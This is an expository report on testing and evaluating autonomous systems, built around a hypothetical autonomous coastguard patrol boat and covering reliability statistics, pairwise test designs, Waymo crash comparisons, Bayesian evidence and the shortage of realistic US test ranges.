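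The flaw in the first row is easier to fix. Ship-tracking records undercount the craft that the boat has to avoid, so the "traffic" factor may be wrong. A few weeks of footage from a camera on the breakwater would show how large the error is.

The Department of Defense warns that assurance cases take a lot of time, become intricate, and leave readers unsure how much confidence to place in the case as a whole. A long case can therefore impress people more than it should. A reader with an hour to review one would do best to find the claim the mission most depends on and look for what could undermine it.

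### Civil standards

Makers of civil products can build such a case to a published standard, UL 4600, which first appeared in the United States in 2020. It covers autonomous products such as driverless cars and calls for a safety case, meaning an assurance case about safety. Makers choose and defend the required success rates themselves. For learned components, the Pentagon's September guidebook recommends AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a University of York process for building this kind of case.

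A general US standard for TEVV is further off. In March 2025 NIST began a pilot project to speed up the writing of AI standards, starting with TEVV and the documentation of models and datasets. NIST writes a "zero draft" and offers it to a standards organisation, which will probably change it. In August 2026 NIST still listed the TEVV text as a draft outline, while the documentation text had become a full public draft. NIST's *Outline* puts specific test methods only in an appendix, because they are so diverse and some are immature. The TEVV-Athlon framework is also a draft. The coastguard can borrow vocabulary and a way of organising the work from these documents, but it will have to choose its own test methods and pass marks.

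NIST has produced more specific guidance on language models. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) describes a draft that tells evaluators to begin by documenting what they want to measure and how they will use the results. The draft recommends automated benchmarks for structured, stable tasks with checkable answers, and considers them less suitable where people take part or conditions change. A later NIST publication distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy across the wider population of similar questions (Jamison, 2026, *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations*). The same distinction applies to the boat, because a detector's score on 500 recorded encounters measures its accuracy only on those recordings, and the coastguard needs an estimate for encounters that nobody has recorded.

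In July 2026 NIST also started a programme that tests models on data their developers cannot see, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*. The first tasks are in quantum science, genomics and public safety. That November, in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), the agency asked for comments on another draft, about measuring how much a model adds to what people can do. ("SI" is "super intelligence", the US government's new official term for AI.)

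### How requirements go wrong

Suppose the boat fails in all nine combinations with both night and thick fog. The developer deletes those nine from the domain and reports that the boat meets its requirement in the other 72. Every number in the report is correct, but if smugglers prefer foggy nights, the coastguard has bought a boat that cannot do its main job. The signs of this practice are a domain document dated later than the test results, and boundaries that follow the failures for no operational reason.

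Changing a requirement after a test is sometimes acceptable. The Department of Defense expects programmes to accept some shortfalls against a minimum when better performance elsewhere preserves the mission. The coastguard could reasonably send a crewed vessel out on foggy nights and use the new boat at other times. Whether such a change is acceptable depends on who makes it and whether the users know. The original domain should stay on file, with the failed combinations marked as failed.

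Planners can also leave conditions out of the domain before testing begins. If the only available test area closes at sunset, they may write a domain without night in it. A domain that matches a test area's opening hours is a strong sign of this. In its framework for operational testing, the Pentagon accepts that testers cannot cover every condition, so gaps are normal. It is more honest to keep night in the domain and record it as untested. Testers can then use their limited time on the new parts of the design that the conditions will strain most, such as the boat's camera in fog.

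The Department cites an analysis of two failures involving Cruise, a US robotaxi company. The analysis found that tests had not covered all the safety-critical features of the operational domain. The cars' neural networks could not predict what would happen when, for example, a pedestrian stepped in front of another vehicle entering the same junction. Cruise essentially shut down its operations after the second failure, which injured a pedestrian. The patrol boat's domain has a similar gap, because a count of nearby craft does not show whether one of them is about to swerve around another.

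A system can also meet a precise, testable requirement without doing its job. The Department compares this to an office that rewards staff for the number of forms they process and gets sloppy forms. The coastguard's revised requirement has the same defect, since a boat that stops whenever it detects anything could pass nearly every trial and never finish a patrol. A quick check is to work out what score the most cautious possible system would get. If it would pass, the coastguard needs a second requirement, such as completing nine patrols in ten on time, and the boat has to meet both in the same trials.

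## How much testing is enough

The coastguard's requirement meant testing the boat in at least 45 encounters in each combination of conditions, even if it never failed. That number comes from a simple formula, which engineers also use to estimate how far a driverless car must travel before anyone can call it safe. The formula's assumptions are hard to satisfy, and for rare, severe failures it requires more trials than any test programme can run.

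### Trials without a failure

Suppose the boat fails in a fraction p of encounters. It succeeds in any one encounter with probability 1 − p, and in n encounters in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. If C is the confidence the tester wants, an unacceptable boat may have at most a 1 − C chance of doing this, so the condition is

(1 − p)^n ≤ 1 − C

Solving for n with natural logarithms, and rounding up, gives

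n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

To show with 90 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 5 per cent, a tester needs 45 encounters without a failure. For a failure rate of 1 per cent and 95 per cent confidence, the tester needs 299, which is ln(0.05) / ln(0.99), or 298.1, rounded up. At 95 per cent confidence, dividing 3 by the failure rate gives nearly the same answer.

A test that allows no failures can reject a good boat. A boat that fails once in a thousand encounters has a tenth of the failure rate that a 1 per cent limit allows, yet it has a 26 per cent chance of failing at least once in 299 encounters. The tester can reduce the chance of rejecting it by accepting one failure in a longer test. The condition becomes (1 − p)^n + np(1 − p)^(n−1) ≤ 1 − C, which raises n from 299 to 473. The good boat then passes 92 per cent of the time instead of 74 per cent.

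The tester has to choose between these plans before starting. If the tester plans for 299 encounters, sees a failure and then extends the trial to 473, a boat with a 1 per cent failure rate has a 7.6 per cent chance of passing instead of 5 per cent.

### What the formula assumes

The formula assumes that encounters are independent, that they resemble those the boat will have in service, and that the boat stays the same throughout. Sea trials rarely meet any of these conditions.

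Trials at sea come in batches. Testers might run 30 encounters a day for ten days, using the same two skiffs, in weather that barely changes during each day. If the day's weather determines whether the detector works, the 300 encounters amount to ten independent trials, and ten successes rule out only failure rates above 26 per cent. For most systems, the effective number of independent trials is between ten and 300. Spreading the encounters over more days, places and crews raises that number.

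It is harder to make tests resemble service. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, a message to a system safety mailing list, Thomas (2016) added a condition to a colleague's estimate of the miles a driverless car would need. The miles count only if the car drives "under the same range and frequency of conditions" as the human drivers in the comparison. A safety officer tells the patrol boat's test crews to steer steadily, so they steer more steadily than holidaymakers in hired dinghies would.

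The boat is also rarely quite the same in the last encounter as in the first, because developers repair faults as the trials expose them.

Even if all the assumptions held, the coastguard would need 299 × 81 = 24,219 encounters to show a failure rate below 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence in each of its 81 combinations. At ten a day, that would take more than six and a half years. Repeating the test 81 times also produces misleading results. A boat that fails in exactly 1 per cent of encounters everywhere would pass in about four combinations by luck. A boat that fails in only 0.1 per cent would fail at least once, and so not pass, in about 21.

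The coastguard could instead run 299 encounters drawn at random from ordinary patrols and make a claim about the boat's average performance. This is feasible, but suppose one encounter in 300 happens on a rough, foggy night in heavy traffic. A boat that fails every encounter in those conditions, and no others, has a 37 per cent chance of passing all 299.

### Covering every pair of conditions in nine runs

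Testers who cannot run all 81 combinations can use a pairwise design, a smaller set of runs that includes every pair of levels from different factors, such as night with thick fog, or a rough sea with heavy traffic. The boat's four factors produce 54 pairs. Each run contains six of them, and these nine runs contain each pair exactly once.

| Run | Wave height | Light | Visibility | Small craft nearby |
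|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.5 m | Day | Over 5 km | 1 |
| 2 | Under 0.5 m | Twilight | 1 to 5 km | 2 to 5 |
| 3 | Under 0.5 m | Night | 200 m to 1 km | 6 to 15 |
| 4 | 0.5 to 1.25 m | Day | 1 to 5 km | 6 to 15 |
| 5 | 0.5 to 1.25 m | Twilight | 200 m to 1 km | 1 |
| 6 | 0.5 to 1.25 m | Night | Over 5 km | 2 to 5 |
| 7 | 1.25 to 2.5 m | Day | 200 m to 1 km | 2 to 5 |
| 8 | 1.25 to 2.5 m | Twilight | Over 5 km | 6 to 15 |
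| 9 | 1.25 to 2.5 m | Night | 1 to 5 km | 1 |

No smaller set would work, because light and visibility alone form nine pairs and each run can include only one of them.

The design is good at finding faults that appear whenever two conditions meet. If the boat always loses track of craft when the sea is rough and traffic is heavy, the failure will appear in run 8. Run 8 also contains five other pairs of conditions, but testers can find the cause by changing one condition at a time. Intermittent faults are harder to catch. If a pair of conditions causes a failure in one encounter out of ten, testers have to do the run 29 times for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it.

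Even if the nine successful runs were random draws from service, they would rule out only failure rates above 28 per cent. Repeating each run 299 times takes 2,691 encounters and supports the 1 per cent claim in those nine combinations. Extending the claim to the other 72 means assuming that no fault needs three conditions at once. The nine runs include only 36 of the 108 possible triples, and they leave out the rough, foggy night in heavy traffic. That assumption is risky for a learned detector, whose errors may not follow any pattern in the four factors. The coastguard would do better to use the nine runs as a quick early search for faults, and then use most of its encounters to test the combinations where a failure would do the most harm.

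### Failure rates too low to test

Some functions need failure rates far below 1 per cent. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) examined software for tasks such as controlling aircraft. The chance of failure usually had to be between one in ten million and one in a billion on a mission of one to ten hours. At one in a billion per ten-hour mission, testers would wait an average of about ten billion hours to see a single failure. That is about 1.1 million years with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running together.

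The arithmetic is correct but, if anything, understates the time needed, because waiting for one failure does not establish a rate. By the trial-count formula, the 10,000 copies would have to run for about 340 years without any failure to support the claim with 95 per cent confidence.

Butler and Finelli also considered ways around the problem. Developers can repair each fault as it appears, plot the falling failure rate and extrapolate. In one experimental program, the failure rate fell from 98 per cent of inputs after the first repair to below 0.1 per cent after the sixth. If that trend had continued perfectly, the program would have reached the target after 23 repairs, but finding the last of those faults would have taken about 340,000 years. Running tests faster than real time helps only if the system receives few inputs. A system that handles one input a day could in theory reach the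 target in about 16 months, but a flight controller handles ten or more a second.

Another option is to run several separately written programs and choose the output by vote. If their failures were independent, two programs that each fail once in 100,000 missions would fail together once in ten billion. Butler and Finelli objected that no experiment could confirm this independence at such low rates. The patrol boat's assurance case has a similar weakness, because the detector and the emergency monitor use the same radar.

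Other specialists largely agree. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, concluded that engineers can scientifically justify only "relatively modest" levels of reliability. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, an international safety standard, highly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding category of software but states that such testing can hardly demonstrate very high reliability. These arguments are about what testing can show, and a developer may still have other good reasons to believe in a very low failure rate, such as a proof about a small program.

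### The calculation for road miles

Driving is a less extreme case. US roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, which at 25 miles per hour is about one death in 3.7 million hours. In *Driving to safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) of RAND, a US research organisation, applied the trial-count formula to that rate, treating each mile as a trial. They asked how many miles driverless cars would need to drive to meet each of three standards of evidence.

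| What the miles must show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, with no failures at all | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The car's own rate, to within 20 per cent | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20 per cent below the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

All the figures assume 95 per cent confidence, and the last row also assumes an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real improvement. The figures follow from the formulas. For deaths, for example, ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) is 274.8 million.

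Kalra and Paddock made this calculation before large driverless fleets existed. Google's fleet of 55 cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode since 2009. Kalra and Paddock imagined 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, which would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and 400 years to cover 8.8 billion. They concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" and would need other methods, such as simulation and closely watched pilot schemes.

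Derek Jones, a software engineer, called the 400-year figure "silly" in a 2025 exchange on the same system-safety mailing list. He calculated that 100,000 cars, each driving an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover the distance in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking whether anyone could prove a car safe before its mass release. By the time 100,000 cars are on the road, somebody has already decided to release them. Strigini is right about the original question, but Jones's calculation is relevant to what people can learn after release.

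A car that is much safer than human drivers would need fewer test miles than the table suggests. The last row assumes 20 per cent fewer deaths and gives 11 billion miles. With 80 per cent fewer deaths, an exact calculation gives about 580 million miles, roughly a twentieth as many, with up to two deaths allowed.

### What 271 million driverless miles support

Google's project became Waymo, which runs driverless taxis. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. In a June post, Waymo (2026) put the total through March at more than 220 million, so the fleet was adding about 50 million miles a quarter.

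Waymo compares its crashes with a human baseline built from police reports and traffic counts. The baseline covers passenger vehicles on the same kinds of road, excluding freeways, in the areas where Waymo operates. Waymo weights the baseline towards the districts where its cars drive most, and counts crashes regardless of who was at fault.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Reduction | 95 per cent interval |
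|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | About 183 | About 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | About 80 | About 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | About 3 | About 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

The counts are calculated from Waymo's published percentages and differences. The intervals use the Poisson distribution, a standard model for rare events, and treat the human rate as exact. They therefore reflect chance variation in Waymo's crashes but not errors in the human rate.

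This is strong evidence about injuries. Even at the pessimistic end of the interval, Waymo's cars had about a fifth as many injury crashes as the baseline predicts. The evidence from a single city can be much weaker. Waymo reports 100 per cent fewer serious crashes in Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about two over the 8.6 million miles there, so a fleet no safer than human drivers would have had about a 15 per cent chance of having none.

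Waymo reports no comparable result for deaths alone. It counts them with serious injuries and says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison. Its 271.3 million miles are close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but passing that figure would not be enough to establish how Waymo compares on deaths, because their calculation requires that there be none and uses a rate for the whole country, including freeways, rural roads and motorcycles. At that rate, 271 million miles would produce about three deaths, so one or two more or fewer would change the result considerably.

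Two further studies support the finding on injuries. Waymo's researchers published a peer-reviewed comparison in 2025 covering 56.7 million miles. It found 85 per cent fewer suspected serious injuries and 96 per cent fewer crashes at intersections, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is a more independent study, not yet peer-reviewed, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund. The researchers read reports of driverless crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Collision Repair Mag gives the resulting counts as 64 crashes in almost 50 million Waymo miles, against 900,509 in about 222 billion human miles. Waymo's rate was 68 per cent lower, with an interval of roughly 60 to 76 per cent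 by the same Poisson calculation. The study found no fatal crashes, but at the national rate human drivers would average only about half a death over that distance.

IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* reports that the rate was 76 per cent lower in Phoenix, 71 per cent in Los Angeles and 35 per cent in San Francisco, but 4 per cent higher in Austin. The Austin figure means little because Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles there.

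### Objections to the comparison

All of these rates depend on mileage that Waymo itself reports. The IIHS researchers chose their own human baseline and judged the crashes themselves, but they had to use Waymo's mileage. No national rule requires operators to publish mileage, and other companies publish little or none, so nobody can make the same comparison for them.

Crash reporting also differs. Operators have had to report even very minor contacts to the federal government, while human drivers fail to report about a third of injury crashes to the police. Waymo therefore raises the human injury rate to account for the missing reports. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74 per cent, rather than 82. The IIHS method has a different weakness, because it had to rely on accounts written by the operators. Streetsblog USA's *Report: Waymo Surpasses the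 Way Too Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) suggests that inconsistent judgements about what counts as reportable might explain the smaller gain in San Francisco.

To test how much operators' descriptions of crashes can mislead, Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, had a language model classify crashes from those descriptions, then compared its answers with the separately recorded damage. The damage showed that the driverless car had hit the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model identified only seven of them. Towing is also a poor measure of severity, because fleets often recover a car that cannot resume driving itself, however slight the damage. Operators recorded 791 crashes in which only the automated car needed a tow, against 159 in which the other vehicle did.

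Many driverless cars are empty when they crash, so they have no occupants to injure. Jang compared crashes of driverless and human-driven cars, and 28 per cent of the driverless-car crashes caused an injury, against 66 per cent of the others. Among occupied driverless cars the figure was 44 per cent, so empty cars account for about 42 per cent of the gap. These figures cover how severe crashes are, not how often they happen. Waymo replies that airbags go off whether or not anyone is aboard, and that its reduction in airbag crashes is just as large. That is a good answer to the claim that empty cars explain the whole benefit, but the overall injury rate probably still understates a passenger's own risk.

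The average driver may also be too easy a standard, as the Streetsblog headline implies, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or texting. Waymo would like to compare its cars with sober, attentive drivers, but nobody records how many miles such people drive. Insurance claims offer a partial substitute. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study that compared claims from 25.3 million Waymo miles with a second baseline, drivers of recent cars with modern safety aids. Waymo still had 86 per cent fewer property-damage claims and 90 per cent fewer injury claims than these drivers, who had better cars than the average driver but not necessarily better driving habits.

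The results also apply only where and when the cars drive. Waymo's cities have little snow, and the comparison leaves out freeways and cannot adjust for the time of day. According to Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026), Waymo suspended its Atlanta service when its cars could not cope with flooding. That was sensible, but the human baseline still includes people who drove in the flood. The same journal quotes Teoh limiting his claim to "the areas they operate". Within those areas, none of the objections is large enough to account for the roughly 80 per cent reduction in injury crashes.

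### Using earlier evidence

Unlike the trial-count formula, Bayesian methods take into account what the tester knew before the first trial. The tester assigns a probability to each possible failure rate before the trials and revises those probabilities as results arrive. A tester who begins by treating every rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely needs 298 failure-free encounters to be 95 per cent sure of a rate below 1 per cent. This is only one fewer than the formula requires, because the tester has added no real information.

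Relevant evidence from earlier tests saves more trials. If the developer has already run 200 encounters without a failure, and the coastguard counts each as half a trial, the number of new trials required falls from 298 to 198. *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation for AI/ML, Autonomous, and Continuously Evolving Systems* (Freeman, Kerr and colleagues, 2023) describes work for the Pentagon's operational test office on Bayesian methods that combine contractor tests, developmental tests, simulation and operational tests. The purpose is to field weapons sooner. The weight given to each source is a judgement, however, and developers benefit when earlier evidence is weighted generously. Testers should therefore set the weights themselves, before they see the new results.

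A conservative version asks for much less than a probability for every possible rate. The tester states only one belief, such as 80 per cent confidence that the boat fails at most once in 1,000 encounters. The method then assumes the least favourable case consistent with that belief. If the belief is right, the rate is exactly one in 1,000, and if it is wrong, the rate is only just above the 1 per cent limit, where failure-free trials have the most trouble exposing it. Writing θ for the initial confidence and ε for the believed rate, the probability that the boat meets the limit p after n successes is at least

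θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

With ε at 0.1 per cent and p at 1 per cent, reaching 95 per cent takes the following numbers of failure-free encounters.

| Confidence before the trials | Encounters needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 326 |
| 80% | 173 |
| 90% | 83 |

A tester who starts with a 50 per cent probability that the boat is good needs more than the original 299 encounters. The numbers differ because the original formula limits how often a bad boat passes, while the Bayesian one gives the probability that this particular boat is good.

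Strigini considers the Bayesian approach more realistic for cars, since nobody would build one without taking many precautions that justify some confidence in advance. But he warns that strong claims remain hard to prove, and that confidence after a period of safe operation depends heavily on confidence before it. In 1993, he and Littlewood gave the example of airliners with a limit of one accident in a billion hours. The flying done before certification added almost nothing to what engineers could already claim, and Strigini and Littlewood found the other evidence unconvincing. Earlier evidence can therefore replace trials only to the extent that it is good, and a realistic test environment remains one of the best ways to get good evidence.

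### After a software update

On a strict reading, retraining the detector resets the count of 299 successes to zero. Most updates leave much of a system's behaviour unchanged, so discarding all the old evidence is wasteful. But keeping all of it assumes that the update did no harm, which is uncertain. The coastguard could give the old trials half weight and would then need 149 new ones. Replaying recorded encounters through both versions of the detector would help it choose the weight. If the two versions respond differently in many of those encounters, the old trials should get very little weight.

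Waymo pools the miles from all its software releases. It explains that splitting them by release would weaken the statistics, and that recent miles dominate the total because the fleet has grown. Pooling is reasonable for judging how the service has affected road safety so far, but it is less informative about the next release, which Waymo assesses separately beforehand.

Suppose one release stays in service for a quarter and covers 50 million miles. At the human rate, it would have about ten serious crashes, so four or fewer would be good evidence that the release is safer than human drivers. Comparing it with the previous release is much harder. At Waymo's past rate, a release would average about half a serious crash per quarter, and an update that doubled the rate would raise the average to about one. Nobody could distinguish that increase from chance. Evidence that an update has not made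 serious crashes more common therefore has to come mainly from more frequent, less serious events and from tests before release.

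## Finding a realistic test environment

The setting of a pre-release test limits what the test can show, because each setting reproduces only some of the conditions of service. The coastguard could test its patrol boat in a closed stretch of water, in the harbour itself, or alongside crews who already work there.

### What the environment has to supply

| Need | What it means for the patrol boat |
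|---|---|
| Representative conditions | Fog, darkness and waves like those in the harbour approaches |
| Other actors who react | Skippers who swerve or slow down when the boat comes near |
| Interference | Radar clutter, and satellite navigation that fails or gives false positions |
| Typical users | Ordinary watch officers, each following several boats |
| Instruments that record the truth | A tracker on every craft nearby, accurate to a few metres |
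| Permission to fail safely | A way to let the boat make a mistake without hurting anyone |
| Repeatability | The same encounter again after a software change |

Few places can supply all seven, because some of them conflict, as realism and safety often do. The boat has to avoid kayaks, but testers can't responsibly send an unproven boat towards a child in one. They could use an empty, remote-controlled kayak, which would make a collision harmless, but it wouldn't behave like a frightened paddler who turns the wrong way. Or they could use volunteers and put a safety officer with a stop button aboard the boat. But if the officer presses it whenever a craft comes within 150 metres, the testers won't learn whether the boat would have stayed the required 100 metres away.

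Realism also conflicts with repeatability, and repeatable tests can require far fewer runs. Suppose the current software keeps its distance in 80 per cent of difficult encounters and an update raises that to 90 per cent. If every encounter is different, testers need about 200 encounters with each version, or 400 runs, for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5 per cent significance level. If they can put both versions through identical encounters, they need only 78, or 156 runs. The lower figure assumes that the update introduces no new failures and that each version always responds to the same encounter in the same way.

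An encounter can be repeated exactly only if the skiff follows the same scripted track whatever the boat does. A real skipper would react, so the encounter would change if the update made the boat turn earlier. The coastguard can use scripted runs to compare versions, but it needs separate, unscripted runs to find out how much the script leaves out.

Testers cannot jam satellite navigation around a working harbour to see how a system handles interference, because nearby ships and aircraft rely on it. The National Academies' *Digital Infrastructure Needs for Operational Testing* (2021) points out that armed forces cannot realistically hide an open-air test, so a rival may learn what the system can do.

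Some operating conditions do not yet exist when a system is being tested. Developers can run a self-driving car on the roads it will eventually use, but they cannot run radar-identification software on signals from enemy radars that have not yet been switched on. The National Academies recommended using intelligence to simulate those signals. They still expected test ranges to have about as much work as before, partly because more flexible systems need more testing.

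### Evidence of a shortage

Participants at a Pentagon workshop in August 2023 concluded that no national range was "ready or willing" to test fully autonomous systems realistically. They gave safety rules and the control of test assets as reasons.

A test range must keep whatever moves or fires inside its boundary. Before a missile test, range officers can calculate where the missile might land and clear the area. During a trial of a crewed vehicle, they can radio the driver. A fully autonomous vehicle chooses its own route, so range officers must either clear a larger area or require a remote operator who can take over. The more often that operator takes over, the less testers learn about full autonomy.

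The workshop proposed portable test kits that testers could take to a suitable place instead of bringing every system to a range. For the patrol boat, a kit might contain trackers for the skiffs, cameras, a radio recorder and an independent stop switch. It would provide the instruments and some of the safety measures, but not extra airspace or permission to jam signals.

The workshop's conclusion records participants' opinions, and they did not count how many requests the ranges had refused. It also combines two different problems, since unready ranges need equipment and unwilling ones need different rules or a reason to accept more risk.

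The Pentagon's operational test office, known as DOT&E, gives a more specific account in its report for fiscal year 2025. In DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources*, the office identifies these gaps, among many others:

| Resource | What is missing |
|---|---|
| Airspace | US and enemy weapons outrange the space available, and ranges need help to obtain and connect more |
| Spectrum | Ranges need more radio emitters, and more kinds, to reproduce crowded and jammed conditions |
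| Threat surrogates (stand-ins for enemy equipment) | The Army has no fighter aircraft of its own to play the enemy, and the Navy will need swarms of uncrewed aircraft and boats as targets for its lasers |
| Environments for many unmanned systems | Ranges need lasting, regularly updated spaces where several systems can operate together safely, with assigned frequencies and instruments |

DOT&E also wants mobile receivers that record every signal present during a test. Without that record, testers may be unable to tell whether jamming or a fault caused a drone to lose its link. The request for lasting environments matters particularly for learned systems, because if a programme dismantles its test site after one event, it has nowhere comparable to test the next retrained version.

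The law requires DOT&E to comment on whether test resources are adequate, so a long list of needs is unsurprising. The office does not say how many tests the gaps delayed or what the missing drone environments would cost. However, its list is consistent with the National Academies' *Enabling DoD's Test Ranges and Infrastructure to Meet Threats and Operational Needs* (2022). DOT&E commissioned that report from an outside committee, which found "pockets of exquisite capability" but also significant shortfalls.

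Large test equipment can take years to arrive, as an example in DOT&E's report shows. The US relies on two ageing ships to collect data on missile tests. In fiscal year 2025 the Missile Defense Agency received $530 million, which will pay for one replacement ship and part of the cost of its radar and a second ship. The agency expects the replacements to be fully operational in fiscal years 2030 and 2031. A test area for small drones also needs a budget, but it should take less time and money.

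### What the US has started since

The US government has announced several test environments since the workshop and has held trials at existing sites. Neither the official announcements nor the press accounts of the projects below include the cost of any project.

| Project | Date | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual proving ground for AI and autonomous systems | Called for in July 2025 | No site, budget or opening date found |
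| Task force on AI sandboxes | Required by April 2026 | No record found of whether it started |
| Reusable system for evaluating AI models | Proposals due in March 2026 | No contract award found |
| Crucible 2 autonomy trials | Planned for June 2026 | No published results found |
| Falcon Peak 26.2 counter-drone trials | September 2026 | Held, with results to go to the armed services |
| Ground robot trial at Fort Knox | October 2026 | Held, with more trials planned for December |

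The virtual proving ground is the most direct official response to the shortage. DefenseScoop's *Trump eyes new Pentagon-led ‘proving ground’ in much-anticipated AI action plan* (2025) reports that the work was to begin by scoping the technical, geographic, security and resourcing requirements. The geographic requirements suggest a physical site, although the word "virtual" suggests a simulation. Breaking Defense called the recommendation "intriguing — albeit vague".

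Congress was more specific about computing. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, enacted in December 2025, orders a task force to develop AI sandboxes. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* describes these as isolated, controlled computing environments for experiments, training and development. The task force must also write standard Pentagon-wide requirements for them. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1534 ("Digital sandbox environments for artificial intelligence")* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, the task force must end by January 2030. Such a sandbox would suit a program that sorts intelligence reports, but the coastguard could learn little from it about how a system performs in fog.

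In March 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the armed forces, and the office that coordinates US intelligence agencies sought a reusable "harness" to test any vendor's AI. According to *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned* (Peck, 2026), the harness must compare people working alone, AI working alone, and the two together. It must also simulate operational stress and failing networks reproducibly, and attack the models automatically. If built as described, it would supply typical users, interference and repeatability, but the conditions would still be simulated.

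Live trials have taken place at existing military sites. Jamison (2026), in *DOW CDAO Selects 25 Companies for Crucible 2 Swarm Forge Initiative*, reports that officials chose 25 companies from 133 submissions for Crucible 2, a five-day event at Camp Blanding in Florida. The event is part of Swarm Forge, which the Department of War describes in its January strategy as a competitive mechanism to discover, test and scale new ways of fighting with and against AI. Some companies were to demonstrate and others only to observe. If half demonstrated, one at a time, each would have had less than half a day, which is enough to show that a system can work but not to estimate how often it fails.

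Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots* describes the Fort Knox trial, in which four ground robots searched rolling country that the organisers chose for its resemblance to Europe. One robot scouted ahead, two followed in support, and the last came over a ridge to assess the result. They moved and detected targets autonomously, but a human had to approve any engagement. Both the enemy and the rocket were simulated, and serving soldiers were not due to take part until December. The account comes from the research agency that ran the trial and includes no failure rate.

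Falcon Peak, a month-long exercise, tested commercial equipment for detecting and stopping drones. Vincent (2026) reports in *How AI agents are informing JIATF-401’s procurement plans after Falcon Peak* that the Pentagon had published common test standards for such equipment earlier in the year. Testers therefore measure the same things at each event and put the results in a shared repository. This makes comparisons fairer at little cost and without a new test range. However, a radar tested in clear desert air may still look better than an equally good one tested in rain, unless the repository also records the weather.

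These trials used existing sites for limited periods. None provided the lasting environment that DOT&E wants, where many autonomous systems could operate together under interference.

### Cyber ranges

Realistic test environments already exist for software that defends computer networks. People practise attack and defence on isolated networks called cyber ranges. *Accelerating AI Development with Cyber Arenas* (Cashman, Milner and colleagues, 2025) argues that larger versions, called cyber arenas, could partly fill the Pentagon's gap in AI test environments. An arena adds a simulated internet, background traffic, organisations with staff, and scoring. Because it is isolated, testers can watch a tool fail without endangering a real network.

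Cyber Yankee 2025, a two-week National Guard exercise on the Pentagon's Persistent Cyber Training Environment, served as a test environment for a network sensor. The exercise simulated an attack on critical infrastructure and involved more than 300 people and about 1,500 virtual machines. Each of the four defending teams had 25 to 30 people and about 200 machines, most of which ran software that imitated office workers. The attackers were also people, so they could react to the defenders. Every third year, the exercise also connects to a real water treatment plant in a disused Indiana town that the armed forces use for training.

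The sensor recorded network traffic and turned it into compact tables for AI analysis. It compressed about 20 megabytes of traffic an hour into about 6 kilobytes, and the virtual machine kept up easily. The connections copying traffic to the sensor unexpectedly kept failing, as they do on real networks, so the sensor sometimes had nothing to record. A laboratory test with a clean data feed would not have revealed this problem. Participants also suggested uses that the developers had not planned, such as logging traffic on slow satellite links.

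This tested whether the tool would run and interest people, not whether it helped defenders. The developers placed it in the area where the attackers prepare, outside the defending teams' networks, and reported no detection rate. A cyber range can copy real conditions more faithfully than anyone can copy a foggy harbour, partly because the real environment is also made of computers.

### Civil routes

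Developers of self-driving cars typically divide their tests between private tracks and public roads. In 2015, the University of Michigan opened Mcity, a test track built as a small artificial town. Testers on such a track can send a dummy pedestrian across the road in the same way many times, but the dummy won't hesitate or turn back partway, as a real pedestrian might.

Developers need permission to test autonomous vehicles among real pedestrians. California issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment. A company also has to show that it could pay $5 million in damages. The permits let companies move into real traffic in stages, but companies can't produce rare events there on demand.

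The European Union's testing and experimentation facilities, which began work in 2023, are shared sites serving four sectors: manufacturing, farming and food, health, and cities. The EU and its member states planned to spend more than €220 million on them over five years. For example, a company can test a weeding robot in a real field without first finding a farmer to host the trial. The facilities suit products that are nearly ready for the market, so a developer with an early prototype may need a different test site.

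A regulatory sandbox under the EU's AI Act provides supervision rather than a place to test. A company develops and tests a system under a plan agreed with a national authority, which gives guidance and writes a report at the end. The authority does not fine a company that follows the plan in good faith, but the company remains liable for any harm. The Act originally required each country to have at least one sandbox operating by August 2026, but the EU postponed this deadline when it amended the Act.

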